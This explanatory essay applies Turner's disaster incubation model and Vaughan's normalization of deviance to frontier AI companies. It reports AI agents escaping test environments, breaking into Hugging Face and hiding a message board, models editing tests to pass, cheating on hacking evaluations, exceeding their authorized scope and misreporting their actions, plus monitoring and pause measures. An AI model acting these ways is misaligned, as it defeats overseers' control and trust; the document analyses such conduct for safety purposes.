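# Frontier AI development and the disaster incubation model

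## Turner's account of how disasters incubate

The disaster incubation model is a theory of why large accidents happen. Barry Turner, a British sociologist, developed it in the 1970s by reading the reports of official inquiries. He concluded that disasters seldom come without warning. For years beforehand, things happen that do not fit what the people responsible believe about the danger, but people miss or misunderstand these events. Turner called this time the incubation period. He called the disaster at the end of it a failure of foresight, because somebody usually held information that could have averted it if others had noticed it, combined it with the other information available and acted.

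Safety researchers have since applied Turner's idea well beyond his own cases. Pidgeon and O'Leary (2000), in *Man-made disasters*, apply it to accidents such as Chernobyl, Bhopal and the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, in which technology and organizational failings interacted. The companies that build the most capable AI systems are a recent candidate for the same analysis. Whether they are in an incubation period depends partly on facts about the companies and partly on what Turner meant by the term, which is narrower than a general feeling that something will go wrong.

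### From three inquiries to a general model

In *The Organizational and Interorganizational Development of Disasters*, published in Administrative Science Quarterly, Turner (1976) compared the public inquiries into three disasters in the British Isles. In 1966 a heap of coal waste slid onto the Welsh village of Aberfan. In 1968 an express train hit a road transporter carrying an electrical transformer over a level crossing at Hixon in Staffordshire. In 1973 fire burned through Summerland, a leisure centre on the Isle of Man. Turner found that the three closely resembled one another in what people had believed and who had told whom, though they had little in common from an engineering standpoint.

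Turner completed a doctoral thesis on the subject in the same year and turned it into a book, *Man-Made Disasters*, in 1978. By then he had much more evidence, which Choo (2008), in *Organizational disasters*, puts at 84 accident reports published by the British government over eleven years. Turner died in 1995 while preparing a second edition, and the psychologist Nick Pidgeon finished it in 1997. Few scholars cited the book at first. The retrospective article *Barry Turner* describes its slow spread among better-known accident researchers, several of whom had reached similar ideas without reading him. It quotes James Reason, who devised the "Swiss cheese" model (in which accidents pass through holes in successive layers of defence), calling incubation Turner's most important concept.

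Turner also had a formula for disaster, which his widow used as the title of *Disaster equals energy plus misinformation* (Howd, 2018). Energy presumably stands for whatever can do the damage, such as a hillside of wet waste or a fast-moving train. Misinformation is everything people get wrong or don't know about it. Nearly all of Turner's work concerns misinformation.

### The definition and the six stages

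Turner defines a disaster as an event, concentrated in time and space, that threatens a society or a fairly self-sufficient part of it with major unintended consequences. The threat arises from the collapse of precautions that people had until then accepted as adequate. UNESP's *A incubação dos desastres*, a set of Brazilian teaching slides on the 1997 edition, gives the definition in full.

Turner's theory is about events that overturn people's belief that a place is reasonably secure. A high death toll does not meet this condition if the people died doing something that everyone already considered dangerous. Applying the theory also requires asking whose beliefs collapsed, because knowledge of a hazard is never spread evenly, and an event that astonishes a company's directors may not surprise the people living next door.

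Turner divided a disaster into six stages. At the "notionally normal" starting point, people share certain beliefs about the hazards around them and follow laws, codes and habits that suit those beliefs. During the incubation period, events that contradict the beliefs accumulate. A precipitating event then makes the accumulated hazard impossible to ignore and brings on the onset, which is the immediate harm. Rescue and salvage follow, while people hastily revise their idea of what is going on. In the final stage, which Turner called full cultural readjustment, society holds an inquiry and changes its beliefs and rules to fit what it has learned.

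Turner thought it mattered little which error came last before a disaster, because so much had built up by then that almost any of several triggers might have set it off. Newspapers nevertheless tend to dwell on the precipitating event. That event, which only dissidents will have expected, exposes connections among things that had seemed separate.

Turner also had doubts about the final stage, readjustment. Leadership Reverie's *The Failure of Foresight* (2022), a blog post on the book, highlights his warning that inquiries solve the well-defined problem revealed by the disaster, whereas the people involved beforehand faced an ill-defined one. Sometimes readjustment barely happens. Elliott (1998), in *Organisational learning from crisis*, studied British football after the stadium disasters at Bolton in 1946, Ibrox in 1971, and Bradford and Heysel in 1985, and found that clubs changed their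 practices little after each one. Some measures that a 1985 inquiry recommended came into use only after the 1989 Hillsborough disaster and another inquiry.

### What happens during incubation

Turner described the incubation period as the accumulation of "an unnoticed set of events" at odds with accepted beliefs about hazards and with the norms for avoiding them. "Unnoticed" is slightly misleading, because he included events that people noticed but misread. Incubation covers cases where people fail to perceive a warning, perceive it without seeing that it signals danger, or see the danger and underrate it. If somebody recognizes a warning, judges it correctly and then responds badly, Turner would more likely have called the result an accident. This distinction excludes many cases that people loosely describe as incubating.

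Turner argued that one person making one mistake can rarely cause a disaster in a place people thought secure without the unwitting help of a large organization. The organization's staff and resources carry the error onward in an orderly way, much as they would carry out an instruction. He used the term "anti-tasks" for undesired results that an organization produces through the same processes as the desired ones. Usually several such chains of error run at once, with no single starting point.

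The 1976 article lists seven features common to the inquiries. Some of the examples below come from Turner's cases and others from later disasters.

- Rigid beliefs. In the summer of 2001 American intelligence agencies held reports that terrorists might use aircraft as weapons inside the United States, but, as Choo relates, officials generally believed that an attack would come overseas.
- Decoy problems, which absorb attention while another hazard develops. The sociologist Diane Vaughan interviewed a manager of the space shuttle's booster rockets for her study of the Challenger disaster; in Vaughan (2004), in *Theorizing disaster*, the manager recalls spending far more time on faulty parachutes, which cost money, than on the eroding seals that later destroyed the shuttle.
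- Neglect of outsiders' complaints. In January 1995 the Singapore futures exchange sent two formal letters to the local arm of Barings Bank about a possible breach of its rules. Nobody at the bank investigated, and a trader's hidden losses bankrupted it the next month.
- Difficulties in handling information. NASA's engineers argued over thick packages of charts for a day at the lowest level of the shuttle's pre-launch review. By the top level, Vaughan found, this had shrunk to two pages and ten minutes.
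- Strangers who add to the hazard. Boys smoking beside the Summerland building started the fire there, and the holidaymakers inside did not know their way out.
- Failure to follow regulations, often because people do not know them or think them out of date. Drivers of slow, heavy loads were supposed to telephone the signalman before using the crossing at Hixon, and the transporter's crew did not know this.
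- Minimizing of emerging danger. In a trial that the drug company Merck ran, patients on its painkiller Vioxx had four times as many heart attacks and strokes as patients on a rival drug. Merck put the difference down to a protective effect of the rival, and went on selling Vioxx until 2004.

These features are connected. An organization with a rigid belief will tend to dismiss an outsider's complaint as ignorance and to treat awkward data as part of a problem it already knows how to handle. Turner suspected that organized work of any kind brings some shared blindness. Organizations coordinate people, he wrote, partly by getting decision-makers to agree that "they will all neglect the same kinds of consideration". Committees need some agreement of that sort to reach decisions, but it becomes dangerous when the neglected matter can kill people.

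Turner also observed, in passages of his book reprinted in *Barry Turner*, that powerful groups can specify which hazards they recognize and which precautions they consider necessary, and can then defend that official version against people who disagree. A complaint from outside therefore has to be right and also has to come from somebody whose view of the hazard counts.

### How a warning can exist and do no good

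Turner's practical question was what stops people from using information that would have warned them. *Disaster Incubation*, by the political scientist Chris Ansell, quotes Andrew Hopkins, another sociologist of accidents, who summarizes Turner's answer in five parts. The information may be completely unknown. Someone may note it without fully appreciating it. Different people may hold pieces that nobody assembles. Staff may fail to pass bad news up to senior managers. Or the information may not fit the organization's existing categories, so there is no form for recording it or department to handle it. Choo adds some more ordinary reasons from the 1997 edition. A warning can be buried in irrelevant material, arrive only when the crisis has begun, or reach an official who treats it passively as routine administration.

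Most of these failures occurred at Aberfan. *Lessons from the Aberfan disaster and its aftermath* (McLean, 2009) describes how tip no. 7 began to slide on the morning of 21 October 1966, from a site some 500 feet above the village and its schools. Hansard (1967), Parliament's official record, puts the dead at 144, most of them young children. Lord Robens, who chaired the National Coal Board, the state body that ran the mine, blamed unknown springs under the tip. But according to Times Higher Education's *It's not too late to say sorry*, everybody in the village knew the Board had been tipping over two springs since 1958. This knowledge had either not reached the people deciding where to tip or made no impression on them. In 1963 an engineer at the local council wrote letters to the Board under the heading "Danger from coal slurry". The member of Parliament Gibson-Watt (1967), in *David Gibson-Watt*,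 cited them in the Commons as warnings the Board had ignored. In Turner's terms, the warnings were noted but not appreciated. When material moved on the tip, the Board classed the movement as a "tailings run", according to Wikipedia's *Aberfan disaster*, meaning a run-off from the surface that left the tip itself stable, and kept adding ordinary waste. A colliery company's chief engineer had also passed a memorandum on sliding tips to his son, later a senior engineer at the Board, but it lay forgotten in a drawer until 1965. The American Geophysical Union (AGU, 2016) reproduces the tribunal's opinion that heeding it would probably have prevented the disaster. Another tip above Aberfan had slid in 1944, yet comprehensive information on the tips was collected only after the tribunal recommended it, as Glamorgan Archives' *The Aberfan Tribunal* records. There was no ready category for the danger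 either, since mining law did not deal with the stability of tips until Parliament passed an act on it in 1969.

Robens argued that nobody could have known, and the tribunal rejected this defence. Turner's model explains why such a defence can be sincere but wrong. The person offering it may not have known, even though the organization did. The opposite mistake is to suppose that the letters and the drawer looked as damning in 1964 as they do in a tribunal report. Turner warned against judging decision-makers harshly with hindsight, and he suggested near misses (events that could have done serious harm but did not) as a useful comparison.

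### Missed signs and reclassified signs

Vaughan's work on Challenger describes a process that is often mistaken for incubation but works differently. The shuttle's booster rockets came in sections, with rubber O-rings sealing the joints. After some flights, engineers found that hot gas had eroded the rings, which the design was not supposed to allow. They identified the erosion as a possible danger, analysed it, and concluded that the shuttle could fly because a second ring would hold if the main one failed. When the shuttle returned safely, that success became a precedent for accepting the same damage next time, and later for accepting somewhat more.

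Vaughan called this the normalization of deviance. *Targets for Firefighting Safety* (Vaughan, 1997), an article for forest firefighters, describes it most plainly: in official decisions, information that people initially viewed as a signal of danger is, "after consideration, reinterpreted as acceptable and non-deviant". By the middle of 1985, the rings were eroding on every flight. To an outsider that looks like a constant warning, but the engineers took the regularity as a sign that they understood the joint, since the rings were eroding about as they had predicted. On 28 January 1986 the seals failed after a launch in unprecedented cold, and Challenger broke up 73 seconds into its flight with seven people aboard.

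The difference from Turner's account lies in what people knew. In Turner's account the sign goes missing or somebody misreads it. In Vaughan's, the right people see it, discuss it, and move it from the list of dangers to the list of acceptable risks, with signatures. She had begun by expecting to find managers breaking safety rules to keep to a schedule. After going through the record, which ran to more than 122,000 pages of NASA documents, she decided that they had followed the rules, and that conformity had caused the disaster. (Roger Boisjoly, the engineer who had objected most strongly to the launch, complained that she made them all "sound like puppets".)

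Incubation and normalized deviance call for different remedies. A better reporting channel might have prevented the Aberfan disaster. It would have helped much less with Challenger, where, in Vaughan's words, "everyone knew about the recurring O-ring damage" and the problem was how they defined the risk. Somebody needed to reopen a question that the organization regarded as settled. Normalized deviance should also produce a paper trail of decisions to accept a deviation, each citing the one before, whereas evidence of an incubating hazard is more likely to be scattered across letters and filed-away memoranda.

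In practice, an organization can do both, accepting one anomaly in writing while it overlooks another. Vaughan thought that her findings confirmed Turner's on the importance of how knowledge is distributed. Part of her explanation is what she called structural secrecy, in which NASA's divisions and its shrinking packages of charts unintentionally hid the seriousness of the problem. It still helps to ask whether people failed to see a particular warning or saw it and accepted it.

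### Frontier AI in brief

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and by extension the companies that build them. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Meta and Chinese companies such as DeepSeek and Moonshot also build large models. Developers run a training process that adjusts billions of numbers inside a model, rather than writing its behaviour line by line. They train it first to predict text well, and then to score well on tasks that people or automatic checks grade. Nobody can tell from those numbers everything the finished model will do, so developers find out largely by trying it.

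An evaluation is an organized test of what a model can do or how it tends to behave. One evaluation might measure whether a model can find security holes in software. Another might record whether a model ignores a restriction when doing so would make its task easier.

Many of the systems under test are now agents, which are AI models that carry out tasks over many steps using tools such as a computer. When asked to repair a website, for example, the model issues a command, the computer runs it and returns the output, and the model issues the next command. This may go on for hours with no person watching each step. An agent's mistakes can go beyond the bad text a chatbot might produce, because an agent can delete files or log into a machine it should have left alone.

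Reward hacking is scoring well on a task in a way its designers did not intend. For example, an agent might be asked to fix a faulty program and graded only on the results of a set of automatic tests. Editing the tests so that they always report success is easier than fixing the program, and it earns full marks while leaving the program broken. If this happens during training, the training process will also reinforce whatever in the model led to the edit, because reinforcement depends only on the score.

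Misalignment, the broader term, is a mismatch between what an AI system pursues and what its developers or users intend. The agent in the example was misaligned in a small, local way, because it pursued passing tests when its developers wanted a working program. Whether the misalignment goes further is much harder to tell. An engineer who finds the edited tests can reasonably log a fault in the grading, fix it and move on. The engineer could also treat the edit as evidence of how the model will behave on other tasks, where the shortcut is worse than a doctored test. A single incident will seldom show which reading is right.

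## The view that frontier AI is in an incubation period

People who think frontier AI is in an incubation period point less to any single incident than to how AI companies behave, which they think is much as NASA did in the years before Challenger. Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues (2026) make this case at greatest length in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*. They note that most warnings about AI concern what the systems may become able to do. They argue that the organizations are prone to drift towards failure however capable the systems become, and that "the pre-disaster period of AI development is still underway".

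Parts of the idea are older. The survey *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) includes a short story about an AI company whose chief risk officer warns that its models are getting good at hacking. The other executives change the officer's mind. A hacker then tries to attack a bank with the new model but fails. When the officer objects to training the next one, the chief executive replies that last time "it turned out to be fine". Terrorists use that model to steal nuclear and biological secrets. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI* (Willison, December 2025) recommended an essay by Johann Rehberger that applied Vaughan's idea to prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that an AI system will read. The worry was that people would stay careless about such attacks until one did conspicuous harm. Barkett and colleagues believe theirs is the first sustained application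 of Vaughan's work to the frontier companies themselves.

Barkett and colleagues cite Turner only once, for the phrase "failures of foresight", and take most of their theory from Vaughan. They therefore say more about warnings that people see and come to accept than about warnings that nobody notices. Like Vaughan, they reject the idea that disasters are caused by "amoral calculators", managers who knowingly weigh the cost of an accident against the profit from ignoring the risk. In their view, replacing the managers would not help, because sincere and competent successors would drift too.

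### Four mechanisms

Barkett and colleagues use "production pressure" to mean the incentive to treat safety work as friction. On the night before Challenger's last launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the booster rockets, argued for a delay because the forecast was below freezing. The schedule had already slipped several times. NASA had once required proof that a flight was safe, but by then the people urging caution had to prove that it was unsafe. According to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*, the engineers failed because they had too little data to persuade the managers. Under the old rule, that lack of data would have been a reason to delay the launch.

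Barkett and colleagues see the same reversal in AI, where a handful of companies compete with one another, the United States competes with China, and an evaluation that finds a problem may hold back a release. Their evidence for this is weak. Three of the four works they cite for the reversal date from 2018 or earlier, years before ChatGPT, so they aren't evidence of how present-day companies decide whether to release a model.

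*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* draws nearly the opposite lesson from Challenger, citing it as proof that catastrophes happen even when competition is weak, since the space race had largely ended by 1986. Vaughan, in a passage quoted in *Barry Turner*, does list the competitive environment among the factors that affected NASA's handling of information. But a launch schedule can put pressure on engineers even without a close rival, and presumably a product launch can too, so ending the AI race might reduce the pressure without removing it.

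False assurance from prior success means treating the absence of disaster as evidence of safety. NASA's engineers used heat-resistant putty as an extra sealant for the shuttle's joints, and since the shuttle kept returning safely, their fixes seemed to work. Barkett and colleagues argue that AI companies treat good scores on benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) as evidence of safety. When a model passes and nothing goes wrong after its release, people take this as confirmation that the model is safe and the tests are adequate, which makes it harder to argue for stricter tests.

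Barkett and colleagues call this inference logically invalid, which goes slightly too far. An uneventful record is evidence of safety, but weak evidence when disasters are rare. A system with a one-in-fifty chance of catastrophe on each use has about a two-in-three chance of getting through twenty uses without one. The evidence is weaker still for AI because each release involves a new and usually more capable model, whereas NASA was flying the same kind of shuttle.

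The main historical case for structural secrecy, which Vaughan had found at NASA, is Three Mile Island, the American nuclear plant where a reactor partly melted down in 1979. A relief valve stuck open, and the operators, facing contradictory instruments, misjudged what was happening in the reactor. Over the years, staff had dealt with minor anomalies through informal workarounds that they did not systematically report, and what they learned never reached anyone with the authority and knowledge to act on it.

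Barkett and colleagues describe the AI counterpart as the separation of safety teams, product teams and leaders, who have different incentives and see different information. A red team (people assigned to attack a system to find its flaws) may document a problem but have no power to change the outcome. Barkett and colleagues also point to safety researchers who resigned in public, complaining that their companies put products first. Those resignations seem to be better evidence of production pressure than of secrecy, since a researcher who leaves because leaders heard the concern and disagreed did get the information to them.

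In July 2026 OpenAI's agents escaped the isolated environment where the company was testing their hacking skills and broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and data. Barkett and colleagues cite OpenAI's report, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), only for the escape, but it contains better evidence for their argument. According to the report, an internal team had seen message-board activity and forbidden internet access in late May, but the leaders who handled a security incident on 5 July did not know that the agents had built a message board.

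The last mechanism is the erosion of independent oversight, as happened with Boeing's 737 MAX, which crashed in October 2018 and again in March 2019. Its MCAS software pushed the aircraft's nose down in response to a faulty sensor. During development, Boeing had given the software more control over the aircraft and let it depend on a single sensor, judging each change acceptable. Boeing employees, acting as representatives of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), did much of the safety analysis that the agency nominally oversaw. When FAA engineers raised concerns about the certification, their managers overruled them.

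Barkett and colleagues think this mechanism may be the most advanced of the four in AI. The companies write their own safety frameworks, which set out the dangerous capabilities they test for and what they will do if they find them. They also run the tests and decide how to act on the results. Expertise accumulates at the companies that build the models, so outsiders fall further behind each year. "Erosion" is an odd word for this, because the FAA gave away independence it once had, while AI's overseers have yet to acquire much. Barkett and colleagues also describe AI governance as embryonic.

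Each historical case mainly illustrates one or two of the four mechanisms. On this view, all four operate at once in AI, where the companies are young and the systems are harder to understand than a rocket joint. Even Boeing made mistakes with the 737 after five decades of experience with it.

### How completed safety processes can carry the drift

The paper's most distinctive claim is that an organization can complete every safety process it has and still drift towards failure, because the drift happens through those processes. This builds on Vaughan's finding that NASA's managers had kept to the rules. In one of her examples, quoted in Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision*, members of the commission that investigated the disaster thought NASA had recklessly set requirements aside by issuing waivers, but issuing a waiver was a formal NASA procedure.

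An AI company could follow the same pattern in a few steps. Suppose it tests a new model for hacking ability, and in one run the model ignores a restriction. Staff write this up, add a safeguard, judge the remaining risk acceptable and publish the result. No incident follows the release. When the next model ignores restrictions in three runs, the reviewers have a precedent, a safeguard with no recorded failures and a test that seems to have predicted correctly, so they approve the release again. Staff have followed and documented every step, but the company now accepts behaviour that would have alarmed it two models earlier.

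If this is right, the usual signs of a responsible company are poor evidence of safety. Barkett and colleagues apply this point to internal safety teams, red-teaming, evaluations and companies' published policies. Tests detect only the problems their designers thought to look for, and companies decide how far to enforce their own policies.

Challenger supports the claim well, but Three Mile Island and Boeing support it less. Barkett and colleagues write that everyday practice at Three Mile Island had moved a long way from the written procedures. That drift involved departing from the rules, so stricter compliance might have helped. At Boeing, they write, engineers knew the risks and the internal culture overrode them under commercial pressure. This sounds closer to the deliberate trade-off that they set aside at the start.

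The claim is also hard to test. If a skipped evaluation and a completed one can both be signs of drift, no company could show that it was not drifting. Barkett and colleagues suggest a partial answer, which is to check whether changes to the companies' safety policies follow new safety information or competitors' moves.

It is also not always clear what AI companies would be deviating from. Engineers who accepted eroded O-rings were departing from a definite design requirement, whereas AI has few standards of that kind. Barkett and colleagues reply that practices which would look deviant against a mature standard "simply become the standard". But companies can't normalize a departure from a norm that nobody ever held. This part of their account is closer to Turner's model than to Vaughan's, since Turner's requires only a shared belief about a hazard, true or not.

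### Turner's seven features beside frontier AI

Barkett and colleagues do not go through Turner's seven features of incubation, so the pairings in this table are not theirs, though several of the AI examples are.

| Turner's feature | Nearest of the four mechanisms | Possible counterpart in frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| Rigid beliefs | False assurance | Treating good test scores and quiet releases as evidence of safety |
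| Decoy problems | None | Work on offensive text while more dangerous abilities grow |
| Neglect of outsiders' complaints | Erosion of oversight, in small part | Little notice for attacks that small security firms report |
| Difficulties in handling information | Structural secrecy | OpenAI's leaders unaware of what one of its teams had seen |
| Strangers who add to the hazard | None | Users and attackers whom the company cannot train or supervise |
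| Failure to follow regulations | Erosion of oversight, in part | Few settled rules, most of them written by the companies |
| Minimizing of emerging danger | False assurance and production pressure | Filing odd behaviour under a risk already judged acceptable |

Turner's account and that of Barkett and colleagues match well on rigid beliefs, information problems and minimizing danger, but they differ on regulations. Turner had in mind people who break rules they don't know about or think are outdated, while Barkett and colleagues are more worried about people who follow the rules. Turner also allowed for precautions that lag behind practice, and this part of his point may be more useful in a field that changes as fast as AI.

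*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* describes a possible example of a decoy, though it doesn't use the term. Developers commonly adjust their models to suit users' preferences. This makes the models less likely to produce toxic language, a common measure of safety. But users also prefer cleverer assistants, so the same training makes the models more capable and may increase the overall risk. This would be a decoy in Turner's sense only if the work on toxic language also drew attention away from the larger danger.

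*What Makes a Warning Shot?*, an August 2026 commentary on the warnings that preceded the Hugging Face break-in, includes a warning that came from outsiders. Between December 2025 and February 2026 an attacker used Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's ChatGPT against nine Mexican government agencies and stole hundreds of millions of records. Little-known security firms published the details, which attracted little attention. In April 2026 Anthropic itself disclosed that its model Claude Mythos Preview had broken out of a test environment and posted on public web pages, but the disclosure was deep inside a 244-page system card, the report that accompanies a new model. The commentary argues that incidents tend to get attention when an AI company stresses that they matter. Turner made a similar point about powerful groups and their official version of a hazard. However, the people who missed these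 warnings were mostly journalists and officials, and the commentary has little evidence on whether the companies ignored them too.

Turner's strangers were people, such as the holidaymakers at Summerland, whom managers could not train and whose behaviour they could not predict. AI companies have millions of users in the same position, including the Mexican attacker. The agents are part of the hazard rather than strangers because the companies built them, even though they turn up in computer systems where nobody expected them.

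Turner's idea of the anti-task, an unwanted result that an organization produces by its normal methods, applies almost literally to AI training. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* describes how OpenAI researchers who wanted a model to give uplifting answers accidentally reversed the sign of its reward while tidying up code. The training process worked as usual but rewarded the opposite of what they wanted, and by morning the model was producing hateful and sexually explicit text.

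Production pressure has no clear equivalent among the seven features. It comes from the structural causes that Vaughan added to Turner's account, which include competition, the organization's structure and regulation. Three of Barkett and colleagues' four mechanisms correspond to those additions. This explains why the mechanisms cover pressures within a company and its dealings with regulators better than they cover bystanders, customers and rival hazards. A company could address all four mechanisms and still be incubating a disaster that somebody outside had already noticed.

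### The argument step by step

Barkett and colleagues do not number their premises. Set out in order, and with the fifth premise added, the argument runs as follows.

1. Before past disasters, the four mechanisms led people to miss warning signs or to accept them.
2. The mechanisms arise from the way organizations manage risk under pressure, whatever the industry and however good people's intentions.
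3. All four are at work in the companies building frontier AI.
4. Warning signs are accumulating at those companies, and their safety processes do not stop people from missing or accepting them.
5. AI systems can do harm on the scale of a disaster, or soon will.

Therefore frontier AI is in a period like the one that came before earlier disasters.

The premise about scale is necessary because Turner's formula for disaster combines energy and misinformation, and the four mechanisms produce only misinformation. A badly run company with a harmless product will have failures, but not disasters. Whether drift leads to disaster therefore depends on how capable AI becomes, although Barkett and colleagues say that their argument holds regardless. The drift itself may occur at any level of capability.

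The evidence that the mechanisms occur in organizations generally comes largely from a review by Sedlar, Irwin and colleagues (2023), *A qualitative systematic review on the application of the normalization of deviance*. According to Barkett and colleagues, the review covers 33 studies from oil and gas, nuclear power, aviation, healthcare and rail, and finds these dynamics in every sector. This makes it plausible that they occur in AI companies too, but doesn't establish how dangerous they are. Charles Perrow, the sociologist who developed the theory of "normal accidents", complained in a passage quoted in *Barry Turner* that investigations look only at systems that failed and never at similar ones that did not. Barkett and colleagues chose their three disasters because investigators had documented them so thoroughly, and they concede that the cases show how the mechanisms work, not how often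 they lead to failure. Many organizations may have all four mechanisms and no disaster, so the argument can't provide a probability of disaster.

Perrow's theory is a rival explanation of the same events. He held that some accidents will happen even under flawless management in systems whose parts interact in complex ways and depend closely on one another. The Foundation for American Innovation's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Are a Normal Accident* (2026) applies this to the Hugging Face break-in and treats it as a lesson learned with fairly little harm. If such an accident would also have happened at a well-run company, it is poor evidence of drift at OpenAI. Barkett and colleagues regard the two theories as complementary, at least for Three Mile Island, but the theories differ on whether anyone should have seen the accident coming.

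The remaining premises are factual claims about whether people at these companies currently see warnings, how they respond, and whether they share a belief in safety that the warnings contradict. There is already some specific evidence about the accumulation of warnings. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes, based on OpenAI's technical report, how the company missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were escaping their test environments. This evidence covers only one company over a few months, so it gives limited support to a claim about the whole industry.

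Barkett and colleagues acknowledge that they have no "smoking gun" and that "consistency is not proof". Resignations by safety researchers, revised safety policies and models that behave worse in use than in tests would be expected if the companies were drifting, but also if they were "learning and adapting under difficult conditions". They grant that people in AI know far more about their risks than NASA or Boeing did at a comparable stage, though they doubt that knowing is enough. Part of their difficulty is that anyone asking whether an incubation period is under way lacks two advantages Turner had. He worked from the reports of inquiries, which had powers to call witnesses and knew which disaster they were explaining.

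## The view that the hazards are being noticed and corrected

One argument that the AI industry is learning in public is that the people who run frontier companies discuss the hazards in interviews and open letters. In Turner's three inquiries, the responsible people's beliefs about their surroundings did not include the hazard. In the days after the Aberfan disaster, Lord Robens told the press that nobody could have known about the springs under the tip, and he may have believed it. The head of an AI company could hardly offer that defence now. A second argument is that on several occasions in 2026 a company stopped or delayed something because of a warning.

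### A hazard that the insiders describe

On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, employees of the leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). The paper says that their companies believe they could be close to automating AI research. It sees "a real risk" that AI's abilities would then grow faster than people's ability to understand or control the systems. It asks only that the US government support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development.

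Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that the number of signatures passed 1,200 within a day. It later approached 1,400. The signatories include Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. In Turner's cases, people of that rank defended the official view that things were safe.

The letter's signatories want the option of slowing down later and don't promise to slow anything now, so Platformer's *The Hugging Face attack was worse than we thought* overstates the letter when it describes the industry as begging for a slowdown. Turner thought organizations hold together partly by agreeing on what to neglect. The letter is still unusual because more than a thousand employees of competing companies signed a statement about a concern they might have been expected to neglect. John Schulman,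 the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, said he signed because the statement "helps establish common knowledge" that companies may need ways to coordinate.

Company heads have been just as open. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, called the break-in the first security breach he had felt "viscerally" and said the world might have to pace AI development, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Government bodies also publish awkward findings. Britain's AI Security Institute reported that every model it tested in a study of hacking evaluations tried to cheat at least sometimes.

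### What the companies stopped or delayed

Halting a training run is a much bigger sacrifice for an AI company than signing a letter. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* that OpenAI had never before paused any of its AI development over safety.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that, straight after the break-in, the company halted work in its research clusters where frontier models could run code or use tools that reached the internet. It also paused reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It held back its largest planned run for longer and restarted it on 28 August.

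OpenAI also expanded its monitoring, which had concentrated on the work it considered riskiest and left out some training and testing that involved tools. It now requires monitoring whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the break-in, uses tools in reinforcement learning or an evaluation. Detectors inspect the model's internal activity as it produces each fragment of text, and pass anything suspicious to other AI systems for closer review. The most serious alerts go to staff, who have 30 minutes to establish that the alarm is false. If they can't, the company expects them to pause the activity. OpenAI estimates that this monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of running the models it covers.

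The 30-minute rule reverses the burden of proof that Challenger's engineers faced, because under it a lack of data is a reason to stop.

A second warning came from a test of Astra, an unreleased OpenAI model that had played no part in the break-in. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability in its safety framework. A model at that level can, for example, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. OpenAI paused any internal work with Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggested that no frontier company had previously committed to slowing one of its own models over such concerns.

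The delay was short. OpenAI confirmed the Critical rating on 1 September and released the model as GPT-6 Astra two days later, less than four weeks after the first announcement. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) justified the release partly with a new test built from the July incident. The test used the hardest tasks from the hacking evaluation that OpenAI's agents had been working on and added tempting routes into the surrounding security infrastructure. GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its usual safeguards, pursued those routes in 56% of trials, and Astra never did.

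That is a large improvement on a problem OpenAI already knew about. Turner complained that inquiries tend to solve the well-defined problem that the disaster has revealed, and his complaint applies here. A model that no longer attacks its test environment may still misbehave in ways nobody has built a test for. OpenAI seems to accept this. Six days after the release, it amended the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) to add that "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings", which is close to rejecting what Barkett and colleagues call false assurance.

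The best single piece of evidence for the learning view came on 28 September, when OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, gave as reasons that the model showed what the company considered high levels of deception and was willing to go beyond what users had asked without checking back (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that the model did worse than its predecessor on two evaluations, one on staying within its authorized scope and the other on reporting what it had done.

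OpenAI saw more deception than before and withheld the product, although no outsider is known to have come to harm from it. If it had normalized the deviance, it would have found grounds to accept the deception, as NASA's engineers did when they analysed the increased erosion.

Anthropic's main correction, a narrower one, was to suspend live internet access for all its internal evaluations. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) reported that Anthropic's model Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites. Anthropic judged the impact minimal, and a company trying to play down the danger would have been more likely to stop there. The timing is less flattering, because Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) had already reported in August that Anthropic's models gained unauthorized access during tests in which somebody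 had accidentally left them connected to the internet.

AI companies also show signs of learning from one another's failures, which British football clubs did not do. Ethan Perez, who leads an alignment team at Anthropic, wrote that the right response was "to act as if the Hugging Face incident had happened to us". He added that no company had a robust solution.

### AI as a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, are also fairly confident that people will catch the hazards in time, but their confidence depends much less on AI companies acting sensibly. *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) compares AI to electricity and the internet, which changed a great deal, but over decades.

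Narayanan and Kapoor's argument depends on separating the invention of AI methods from the development of useful products, and both from the slow adoption of those products by people and organizations. A laboratory can improve a model in months. A hospital that wants to use it has to change its procedures, train its staff and satisfy its regulators, and it will move most slowly where mistakes are most dangerous. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore expect a system to work reliably on minor tasks before anyone trusts it with important ones. They expect most of its faults to appear along the way, while they are still easy to fix.

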